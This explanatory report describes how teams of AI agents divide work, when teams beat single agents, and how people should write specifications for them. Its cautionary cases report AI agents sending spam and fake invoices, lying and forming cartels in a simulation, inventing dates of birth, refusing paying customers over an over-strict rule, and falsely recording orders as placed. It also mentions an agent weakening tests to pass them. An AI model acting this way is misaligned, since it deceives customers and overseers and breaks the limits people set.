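# How teams of AI agents divide and coordinate work with little human involvement

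## What an organisation run mostly by AI agents is

An organisation run mostly by AI agents is a group of AI programs that splits a goal into tasks, does the tasks and assembles the result. People choose the goal and set the limits, but take little part in the work. The programs run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As of late 2026, software companies and AI laboratories use such groups mainly for work that is easy to divide, such as searching many sources at once or looking for security flaws in many files.

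### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model writes a request, for instance to search the web or run a program, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next request, repeating this until it judges that the goal is met. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an account of a product that answers questions by searching the web, uses nearly the same definition.

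The software around the model is the harness. It gives the model its tools, memory, messages and limits, and it can be very small. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. The core of the harness was a loop of a few lines. It started Anthropic's model Claude with a file of instructions, and started it afresh each time it finished. Without such a loop, a coding agent tends to solve part of a long problem and then wait for a person to reply. (One agent shut down the program running its loop by accident, and so ended its own run.)

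The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text outside the window doesn't affect what an agent does unless a tool brings it back in. In Anthropic's research system, the window held 200,000 tokens and the system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent first saved its plan to a separate memory.

### One run, from request to result

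Suppose a user asks Anthropic's research system for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. (Anthropic used this question in its own tests.) The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator makes a plan, saves it and creates several workers, often three to five at once. A worker, which many sources call a subagent, is an agent that carries out an assigned part, which here might be a share of the companies. Each worker has its own context window. It runs searches, evaluates the results, refines its queries and returns a condensed answer, so the orchestrator doesn't have to process every page the workers read.

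The orchestrator then combines the answers and decides whether gaps remain. If they do, it creates more workers or changes the plan. Once it has enough, it passes everything to another agent, whose only task is to match the report's claims to the passages in the sources that support them. The report then goes to the user, whose only other involvement was typing the question. In the version Anthropic described, the orchestrator waited for each batch of workers to finish and could not redirect a worker midway, and the workers could not coordinate with each other.

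An agent organisation is a group of AI agents that have different tasks or roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal, with people setting the goal and the limits. The three conditions on the agents come from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, and this report adds the role of people. A hundred copies of a coding agent working on unrelated tasks are not an organisation, and neither are agents that compete with each other in a market.

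A team of agents can work without an orchestrator. Carlini's 16 agents had none. Each chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small file into a shared folder, which stopped the others from taking it. People usually decide how the agents are organised, but in an incident in July 2026 OpenAI's agents organised themselves.

### Four jobs, and who does them

All delegated work involves setting a goal, splitting it into parts, doing the parts, and accepting or rejecting the result. AI products differ in how many of these four jobs people have handed over to AI.

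| | Setting the goal | Splitting it | Doing the parts | Accepting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Person | Person | Model | Person, answer by answer |
| Supervised coding agent | Person | Mostly the agent | Agent | Person, at each stop |
| Agent organisation | Person | Agents | Agents | Agents and automatic tests for the parts; a person for the whole |

A chatbot user with a large problem has to break it into questions and judge each reply. A supervised coding agent takes a larger request, such as adding a feature to a program, and works out the steps itself. But it repeatedly stops to ask a question or report its progress, and the programmer can review the work each time.

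In an organisation run mostly by AI agents, work rarely stops to wait for a person. Shen and colleagues built a software team in which a project-manager agent received a requirements document, split the job into sub-tasks that could be done in parallel, and assigned them to coding agents through a ticketing system. When a coding agent finished a sub-task, it asked another coding agent to approve the work, and that agent could reject it with comments. Agents therefore divided the work, did it, and handled much of the approval.

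For the compiler, Carlini set many of the criteria for accepting the agents' work in advance, by writing tests. Most of the human effort went into these tests and the feedback they gave the agents, because the agents would work towards whatever the tests measured, and a faulty test would have led them to solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change. Even so, Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

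How far people can hand over the job of accepting finished work depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves more than splitting up work, because whoever delegates also passes on authority and responsibility, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. If a machine can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof, the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever did the work. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it calls for a trusted delegate or intensive oversight. The paper also distinguishes tasks that people can undo, such as drafting an email, from tasks they cannot, such as sending it, and recommends tighter control over the second kind.

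### Where such organisations exist

The clearest cases are in software. Carlini's agents worked for two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system kernel. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off, and it relies on GCC for one step of building Linux for ordinary PCs.

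*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes current practice in companies, based on notes from an industry event in November. Clement Pang presented Intent, an open-source system that coordinates many coding agents. It stores the work as a graph showing which tasks block or conflict with others, and it keeps the specification outside any agent's context window, where all the agents can read and edit it. David Cramer, co-founder of the software company Sentry, presented Junior, which makes more commits (saved changes to the code) than anyone else at the company. But Junior is one agent with one set of instructions, and Cramer advises against giving agents roles to play. A company can therefore hand a great deal of work to AI without having an agent organisation. Cramer also said that human attention now limits how much Junior gets done.

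In research, Anthropic's search product is a working example that ordinary customers use. In security testing, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The agents had the same instructions and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities.

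Agent-run businesses are still experiments. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company Andon Labs went from one vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within about a year. In its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop fits the definition only loosely, because Luna delegates the shop-floor work to people.

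### How agents differ from employees

Designers of these systems often give agents roles from a human office, such as project manager, intern and sometimes chief executive. Comparing the agents to office staff is useful for describing who does what, but it misleads in several ways.

An operator can add agents to a team by copying existing ones, so nobody has to recruit or train new members. An agent can also switch quickly between tasks, such as testing code and writing documentation. Agents are easy to replace, too. In Pang's system, a long-running agent can hand over to a new one before its context window overflows. The two exchange information, and then the old agent stops.

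When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Thirty people would probably have picked thirty different names. Agents differ only in their context, harness and model, so where these are alike the agents tend to act alike. They also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second opinion from a copy less useful than one from a second person.

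Employees learn a good deal about their workplace incidentally, from old projects and overheard conversations, but an agent has only what its model learned in training and what is in its context window. Each of Carlini's agents began in an empty workspace with no memory of earlier sessions and spent considerable time getting oriented, so the agents were instructed to keep detailed notes for those that came next. A lack of context can also help in code review. Pang reported that agents reviewing code without having seen the discussion behind it regularly spotted an option that the original agent had not considered.

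The last difference is how much effort it takes to explain a task compared with doing it. In a human firm, an hour's meeting can steer weeks of work. For agents, Anthropic concludes, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. One agent has to write the explanation and another has to read it, and the task itself is mostly reading and writing too. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured ratio, but it weakens the usual case for meetings and fixed specialists, because an agent may as well do a task itself if briefing a colleague takes as much effort.

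### Two older ideas about dividing work

Computer scientists studied how machines could divide work long before language models existed. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that computers in a network share out tasks by bidding. A computer with a task to give away, called the manager, announces it to the others with a short description, the conditions for taking part, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks best. The roles aren't permanent, and the winner, called the contractor, can become a manager itself by splitting the task and announcing the pieces. Both sides choose whom they work with. In Smith's simulated sensor network, managers selected sensors to get a good spread, while sensors looked for the nearest manager.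 A person had to extend the network's formal vocabulary for every new kind of problem, which is largely unnecessary when agents can write their announcements in plain English.

Bidding settles who does a task but not how to divide it. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them, as when employees deal more with their own department than with others. Simon's example is a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside, with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on either side of a room wall, and not at all between cubicles that share no wall. After a few hours each room has an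 even temperature but the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is even. In the short run, then, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one temperature reading per room is enough to work out how that room affects the rest of the building.

### An invented example: 600 supplier contracts

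In an invented example, a company gives a group of agents 600 supplier contracts and asks for a register of the risks in them and a draft renewal letter for each contract. An orchestrator creates 20 workers and gives each 30 contracts. People have set the goal, the agents will split and do the work, and the company still has to decide who accepts the register and the letters.

Most of this work is easy to divide. The notice period in a cleaning contract does not affect the liability clause in a software licence, so two workers can read the two documents at the same time without communicating. The tasks have no dependency between them, which means that neither needs the other's result and they do not change the same thing.

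But the company has also set one system-level goal, meaning a requirement on the combined result that no single part can satisfy alone. The total it commits to suppliers under the same owner must stay under €5 million. Suppose three workers each draft a €2 million renewal letter, for three suppliers that have different names but the same parent company. Each letter is well within the cap, but together they come to €6 million.

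In Simon's terms, the contracts are nearly decomposable, and the cap is the weak connection between them. A worker can comply with the cap without reading the other 570 contracts, as long as there is a running total for each supplier group. But some agent would have to keep that total, and it would first have to find out that the three suppliers share an owner, which the three contracts might not mention.

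## Deciding whether a task needs more than one agent

Work that is easy to divide is not always worth dividing. In the invented example, 20 workers could share the 600 supplier contracts, but one agent could also read them all in turn, without having to brief other agents or reconcile their results. A team should therefore be compared with the single-agent baseline, meaning the same model doing the whole task alone.

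### What extra agents add, and what they cost

The most obvious benefit of using several agents is speed, since they can work at the same time. Separate context windows also help, because a model's answers can get worse as its window fills with irrelevant text. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent diagnosing a fault. Looking up the customer's order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to the agent's window, while a separate agent could read that history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Several agents can also search more widely by starting in different places, so a poor first guess by one doesn't commit the others to the same path.

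But dividing work among agents also takes time and tokens, and loses information. In Anthropic's testing, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, and the agents use tokens to message each other and to summarise their results before handing them over. Information is lost because every summary leaves something out. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

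Agents pass on their errors along with their results. In the invented contracts example, suppose a worker misreads a 90-day notice period as 60 days and enters that in the register. An agent that drafts the renewal letter from the register, without opening the contract, will repeat the mistake with no way to notice it.

### How long the work takes

A simple formula shows why more agents don't always finish sooner. Let s be the work that has to happen in sequence, p the work that agents can do in parallel, n the number of agents and c the coordination cost per agent. The elapsed time is then

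s + p/n + cn

Suppose the invented contracts job has 4 hours of sequential work, for planning at the start and assembling the register at the end. Reading and drafting take another 60 hours, at six minutes a contract, and each agent adds three minutes (0.05 hours) of coordination.

| Agents | Sequential work (s) | Parallel work (p/n) | Coordination (cn) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 0.05 | about 64 |
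| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 35 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.75 | about 7.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 9.6 |

The job takes the least time when one more agent would add as much time as it saves. Going from n agents to n + 1 saves about p/n² hours and adds c hours, so the best number is roughly the square root of p/c. Here that is the square root of 1,200, or about 35. There is little reason to use that many, since 20 agents take only half an hour longer, and no number of agents can finish the job in less than the 4 hours of sequential work.

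Real teams may do worse. The formula assumes that each agent deals only with an orchestrator. If every pair of agents had to spend three minutes coordinating, one pair after another, the best number of agents would fall to 11. They would take about 12 hours, and 35 agents would take more than 35 hours. The formula also assumes that dividing the work doesn't create more of it. If the workers had to read three times as much in total because they all needed the same background, 20 agents would take 14 hours instead of 8.

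Anthropic has reported different effects on speed from using several agents, and the extra work that teams do helps explain why. In its 2025 article on its research system, Anthropic reported that running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, compared with its early agents, which searched one step at a time. In January 2026, it warned that teams often take longer overall than one agent because they do much more computation, and that the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness.

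### Which tasks gained from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the success rates of one agent and four kinds of team. The study tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an architecture and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, as was average compute, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

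The teams differed in topology, meaning which agents could communicate with each other. In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debated with each other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct contact between workers.

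| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common business tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
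| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and business tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The agents' logs show why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and all the agents could see the inventory. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed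 the effect on operations, because none needed the others' results. A single agent tended to work through such sources one by one and cover too few of them.

Teams also gained less where one agent was already good. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. It predicts that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, this rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent.

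The 45% threshold is much less certain than it looks. Each of the 16 combinations had only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The equation term that produces the threshold also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how similar results from the same benchmark are. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a directional pattern.

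Mistakes spread less when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with one agent, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that one agent failed, and centralised teams failed 53.7%.

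The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. To calculate this, Kim and colleagues split the configurations into five parts, fitted the equation to four of them and predicted the scores in the fifth, then repeated this for each part. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than using the average score for every configuration. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so those three factors account for most of the full equation's predictive power.

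The equation also picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for picking at random and 54% for going by the model's ability alone. It could do this and still predict scores badly, because it only has to get the order right. If it put all five scores 15 points too high, it would still pick the best architecture. But the 87% applies to benchmarks already in the data. Predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the data remained difficult, so a company with a new kind of task can treat the equation as a hint at most.

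### When the agents serve a customer

In all six benchmarks, the agents received a task and worked on it without further input. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on agents that help a customer in conversation. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance and dating every later change to it. A language model played the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the customer could also change settings on the device. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent with sole access to the database, and an adviser on company policy.

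Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, Yang and Shi found no sign that the team helped. Thirteen combinations of model and business passed their technical checks, and the team did worse than one agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted a loss in the ten combinations where one agent scored clearly above 45%, but always predicting a loss would have been just as accurate there. Only two combinations were clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, and the team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 percentage points.

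The token limit explains part of this. The team could write up to four times as many tokens per conversation as a single agent needed for a fairly long one, and it often ran out before finishing. Conversations that ended this way accounted for 74% of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two combinations below 45%, using 5.5 times as many tokens, but still lost by 10 points in the other. A likely reason is that customers reveal what they want gradually, so nobody can divide the task in advance.

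However, the team's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record, when the plan required 90%. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the study with it. The results also depended on which model played the customer. With a different one, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team. The study is therefore good evidence against applying the 45% rule to customer service, but weaker evidence against using any team there.

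### One agent with a library of skills

In many teams, the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. One plans, another solves and a third checks. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converted three such teams into single agents with skills. A skill is a written procedure with a short description, and the model picks it when the description fits the task. Each single agent did all the steps in one call to the model, while the teams had needed three or four.

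On average, the single agents used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. Their accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old, and the tests were easy for it. Still, there seems to be little benefit in using a team that only passes one text from role to role.

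According to Li, the conversion works only if the steps can run one after another and the agents all see the same history and use the same model. It fails when agents have to try a problem independently, hold private information or argue opposite sides.

A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from. In tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from a library of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 distinct skills, but chose wrongly far more often when one or two similar skills were added for each. Sorting the skills into categories and having the model choose a category first restored much of the accuracy.

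Anthropic gives similar advice about tools. An agent with more than 15 or 20 tools may struggle to choose between them, and one remedy is to divide the tools among specialised agents. But Anthropic suggests first trying a search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

### The dispute, and the question of equal compute

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published seemingly opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic reported that its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better on an internal test than Claude Opus 4 alone. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build teams of agents.

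Cognition's argument was about lost context. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two workers building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One misunderstands its assignment and paints a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. Sending both workers the original request would help, but the bird and the background could still end up in different styles, because every action involves small, unstated decisions that the other worker can't see. A single agent with the full history avoids this. If the history gets too long, another model can compress it, though Yan concedes that this is hard to do well.

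The disagreement arose partly because the two sides had different tasks in mind. Searching the web is mostly reading, and two agents that read different pages can't interfere with each other's work. Anthropic said that most coding was a poor fit for teams because it involves fewer tasks that can run in parallel. Cognition has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams now work in practice if only one agent writes and the others contribute advice or review. Devin can also split a large job among copies of itself and manage them. But Yan still calls loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction".

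The rest of the dispute is about compute. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% therefore reflects both the use of a team and a larger token budget.

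Most of the advantage of teams disappears when researchers hold the budget equal. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that take several steps to answer, and the single agent matched or beat the teams. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that passing information through a further step can lose some of it but cannot add any. An agent's summary therefore can't give another agent more information about the sources than the sources contain. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context window. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when it doesn't, for instance because the text is very long.

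One model can also use a larger budget by trying a task several times and taking the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with teams that software had designed automatically. The teams did consistently worse and cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatic ones, so poor design was part of the problem. *PACE* (2026) pools 516 team configurations from nine studies and finds an average score about 2.6 percentage points below each study's baseline. One study supplied 180 of the configurations and had the lowest average, so the average loss across the others was smaller.

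Equal compute can mean several things. Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, but their centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task, while one agent took 7.2. Yang and Shi counted only the tokens the agents wrote. In their pilot, one agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of the same instructions.

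Researchers have to hold compute equal to find out whether coordination itself helps. A company instead needs to know whether one agent could use the extra tokens to get a better result, and sometimes it can't. On Anthropic's question about S&P 500 board members, a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and never found the answer.

Unequal budgets can also make a team look far better than it is. In Anthropic's August 2026 vulnerability search, a group of agents with a shared forum made 266 findings, while independent agents, each assigned to a section of code, made 21. But the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group made about 10 findings per million tokens and the independent agents about 3. The group could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and roughly half of the group's findings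 were outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per finding.

Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the independent agents found 9 that the group missed despite its larger budget. Coordinating seems to have helped the group choose better places to look. Its members went wherever vulnerabilities seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

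### A short decision procedure

1. Run one agent on a sample of the work, with careful instructions and the right tools. Record its success rate, time and tokens.
2. If the result is good enough and arrives soon enough, stop there. A success rate above about 45% is a reason to doubt that more agents would help, but it doesn't settle the matter.
3. Otherwise, find out what went wrong. Rewrite the instructions if the agent misunderstood them, and reorganise its tools or skills if it chose the wrong ones. Consider a team if the agent ran out of context, searched too narrowly or took too long.
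4. Check that most of the work splits into parts with few dependencies. If each step needs the one before, keep one agent.
5. Estimate the elapsed time with the formula, allow for 3 to 10 times the tokens, and decide whether the result is worth that much.
6. Try a small team, with an orchestrator that checks the work, against one agent that has the same budget and may use it for several attempts. Keep the team only if it does better.

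In the hypothetical contracts job, limited context doesn't justify a team, because the harness can start one agent afresh for each contract. The remaining reason to use a team is to save time. One agent needs about 64 hours, so a company that can wait three days doesn't need a team. If it needs the letters tomorrow, 20 workers could finish in about 8 hours, provided that one agent keeps the running total for each supplier group.

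## What people must settle before the agents start

The 20 workers in the invented contracts job can keep to the €5 million cap only if someone has told them about it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) advises teams to assume that agents have only the information written down where they can reach it. So people have to write a specification first. It states the goal and its limits, ranks goals that may conflict, sets the tests for accepting the result, and names who may change the specification and who is responsible for the outcome.

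### The goal and its limits

People who give agents a goal must also decide what the agents may sacrifice for it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave seven agents, each running on a different model, $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. Over the next 72 hours, the agents earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. One agent sent so many that its email providers blocked it, so it began billing strangers through the payment service Stripe for work it had not done. The fake invoices came to $12,431, and the company voided them at once. All seven agents had the same instruction, with no list of forbidden methods, so the experiment can't show how much such a list would have helped.

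More capable models don't remove the problem. In Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model the lab had tested by July 2026, but it also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds (Novak, 2026, *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*). In the contracts job, an agent told only to get the best renewal terms might invent a cheaper quote from a rival supplier. The specification should explicitly forbid that.

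### Which goal gives way

Limits can conflict with the goal or with each other. If people don't rank them beforehand, the model will, and another model may rank them differently. In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which agents on three models started 15 real online businesses. The rules included delivery within 24 hours and a ban on unsolicited sales messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra applied the delivery rule too strictly and refused people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was free within the 24 hours. When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, agents had to choose between being honest and getting the business running. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to.

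How people word the goals they rank also matters. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office, and it gave away too much. They added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. A limit on total revenue given up would have covered discounts, refunds and credits.

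### Tests for accepting the result

An acceptance test is a check, fixed before the work starts, that decides whether the result is good enough. Without one, the agents decide for themselves when they have finished. According to Wroblewski, Clement Pang, who built the coordination system Intent, finds that models often stop early because they treat unfinished work as done. Before a conference in June 2026, another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, took dozens of orders at once from journalists at Fortune. Lichtenberg reports that it recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. A simple test would have exposed this by counting an item as bought only when the supplier had confirmed the order.

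Agents can work towards a test only if they can take the measurements it relies on. An OpenAI team had agents write an entire software product and gave them access to the program's logs and performance data. The engineers could then set requirements such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). Prose is harder to test, but Anthropic applies rubrics and style guides to technical documents. Its teams review an agent's work by hand at first, partly to find out what the checklist should contain. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a person will have to keep giving feedback when success is a matter of preference, as with a logo.

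In the invented contracts job, a lawyer could read 30 contracts chosen at random without showing the agents the answers. If the agents' register matches the lawyer's answers on all 30, the company can be about 95% confident that the register is wrong on fewer than 10% of contracts, which still allows for nearly 60 bad entries out of 600. A perfect match on 100 contracts would lower the limit to about 3%, or 18 entries, but the lawyer would have to spend more time reading.

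### Who may change the specification

People must decide whose instructions count before the agents start, because an agent trained to be helpful may go along with whoever is talking to it. When Claudius held a vote among Anthropic's staff to name the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the experiment had to put Cash back in charge. Anthropic attributes many of the shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful.

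Other agents are a second source of unwanted changes. In Pang's system, the agents can edit the shared specification as they work, which is useful for recording findings and progress. But an agent that can also edit the acceptance tests could pass a test by weakening it. It is safer to let agents edit the notes and task list but let only named people change the goals, limits and tests, though agents can still propose changes to these. Anthropic advises teams to name the agents that may suggest new projects, because not every agent will have the necessary skills or have earned enough trust.

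### Who answers for the result

Someone has to be responsible for noticing when the overall result is wrong, even if every agent has done its part. A second agent's approval is a poor substitute. When an Anthropic engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January, both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

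The company can also record who is responsible for what during the work. According to Wroblewski, the agent Junior at Sentry lists the person who requested a piece of code as the code's co-author, so each change can be traced to a person. An engineering team at Anthropic keeps a roster of its people and agents, with the tasks each one is responsible for.

### Keeping the specification outside any agent's context

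An agent can lose a specification that exists only in its context window. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs since April 2026. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, although the café has only a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected earlier orders had left Mona's context window.

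With several agents, there are more ways to lose part of the specification. Each of 20 workers has its own context window, so if the company lowers the cap at noon, a worker with an old copy will keep following the old cap. An orchestrator may also leave out a condition when it restates the specification. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misreadings of the original intent can spread down a chain of delegation when each agent carries out any instruction that looks safe. If all the agents can read one shared document, a worker at the end of the chain can check its assignment against the original. The company can also see every change to the document and who made it.

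Storing a rule outside the context window doesn't guarantee that an agent will look at it. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months. The policy was still in Luna's memory, and Luna returned to it when the lab asked it to search there (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). So the harness should bring up a rule when it applies, for instance by showing a worker the group's running total before it drafts a letter.

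Giving agents all their instructions at the start doesn't work well either. OpenAI's team first tried one large instruction file. Lopopolo explains that it crowded out the task, gave every rule the same weight, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

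Agents can help people write this. In one arrangement Pang uses, one agent questions the user to draw out the specification, and a second only criticises the draft.

### A specification for the contracts example

The company, its staff and its rules are invented, as before.

In a specification for supplier contracts, agents must produce a register of the risks in all 600 contracts and a draft renewal letter for each by 17:00 the next day. Three limits apply: agents may not send the letters, the letters must contain no false statements, and they must commit the company to less than €5 million in total for suppliers under the same owner, counting the full value of each renewal. These limits take priority, followed by accuracy, covering all 600 contracts, and the deadline. When goals conflict, agents follow the higher one and record what they gave up. If a supplier group would reach €5 million,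 they hold all of its letters and refer the group to the head of procurement, without changing prices or contract lengths to fit. They also hold a letter if the supplier's owner is unknown. For the work to be accepted, every risk in the register must cite a clause, the register must match a lawyer's reading of 100 contracts not identified to the agents, and a separate calculation must confirm every group total. The head of procurement accepts or rejects the register and letters, and is the only person who may change the specification, though agents may propose changes in the shared log.

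The rule about holding all of a group's letters applies to the three €2 million renewals for suppliers that share a parent company. If the agents held only the letter that broke the cap, they would hold whichever renewal was finished third, even if that supplier mattered most. Holding all three leaves the choice to a person. The rule against changing prices or lengths prevents a worker from cutting a three-year renewal to one year to fit the total under the cap.

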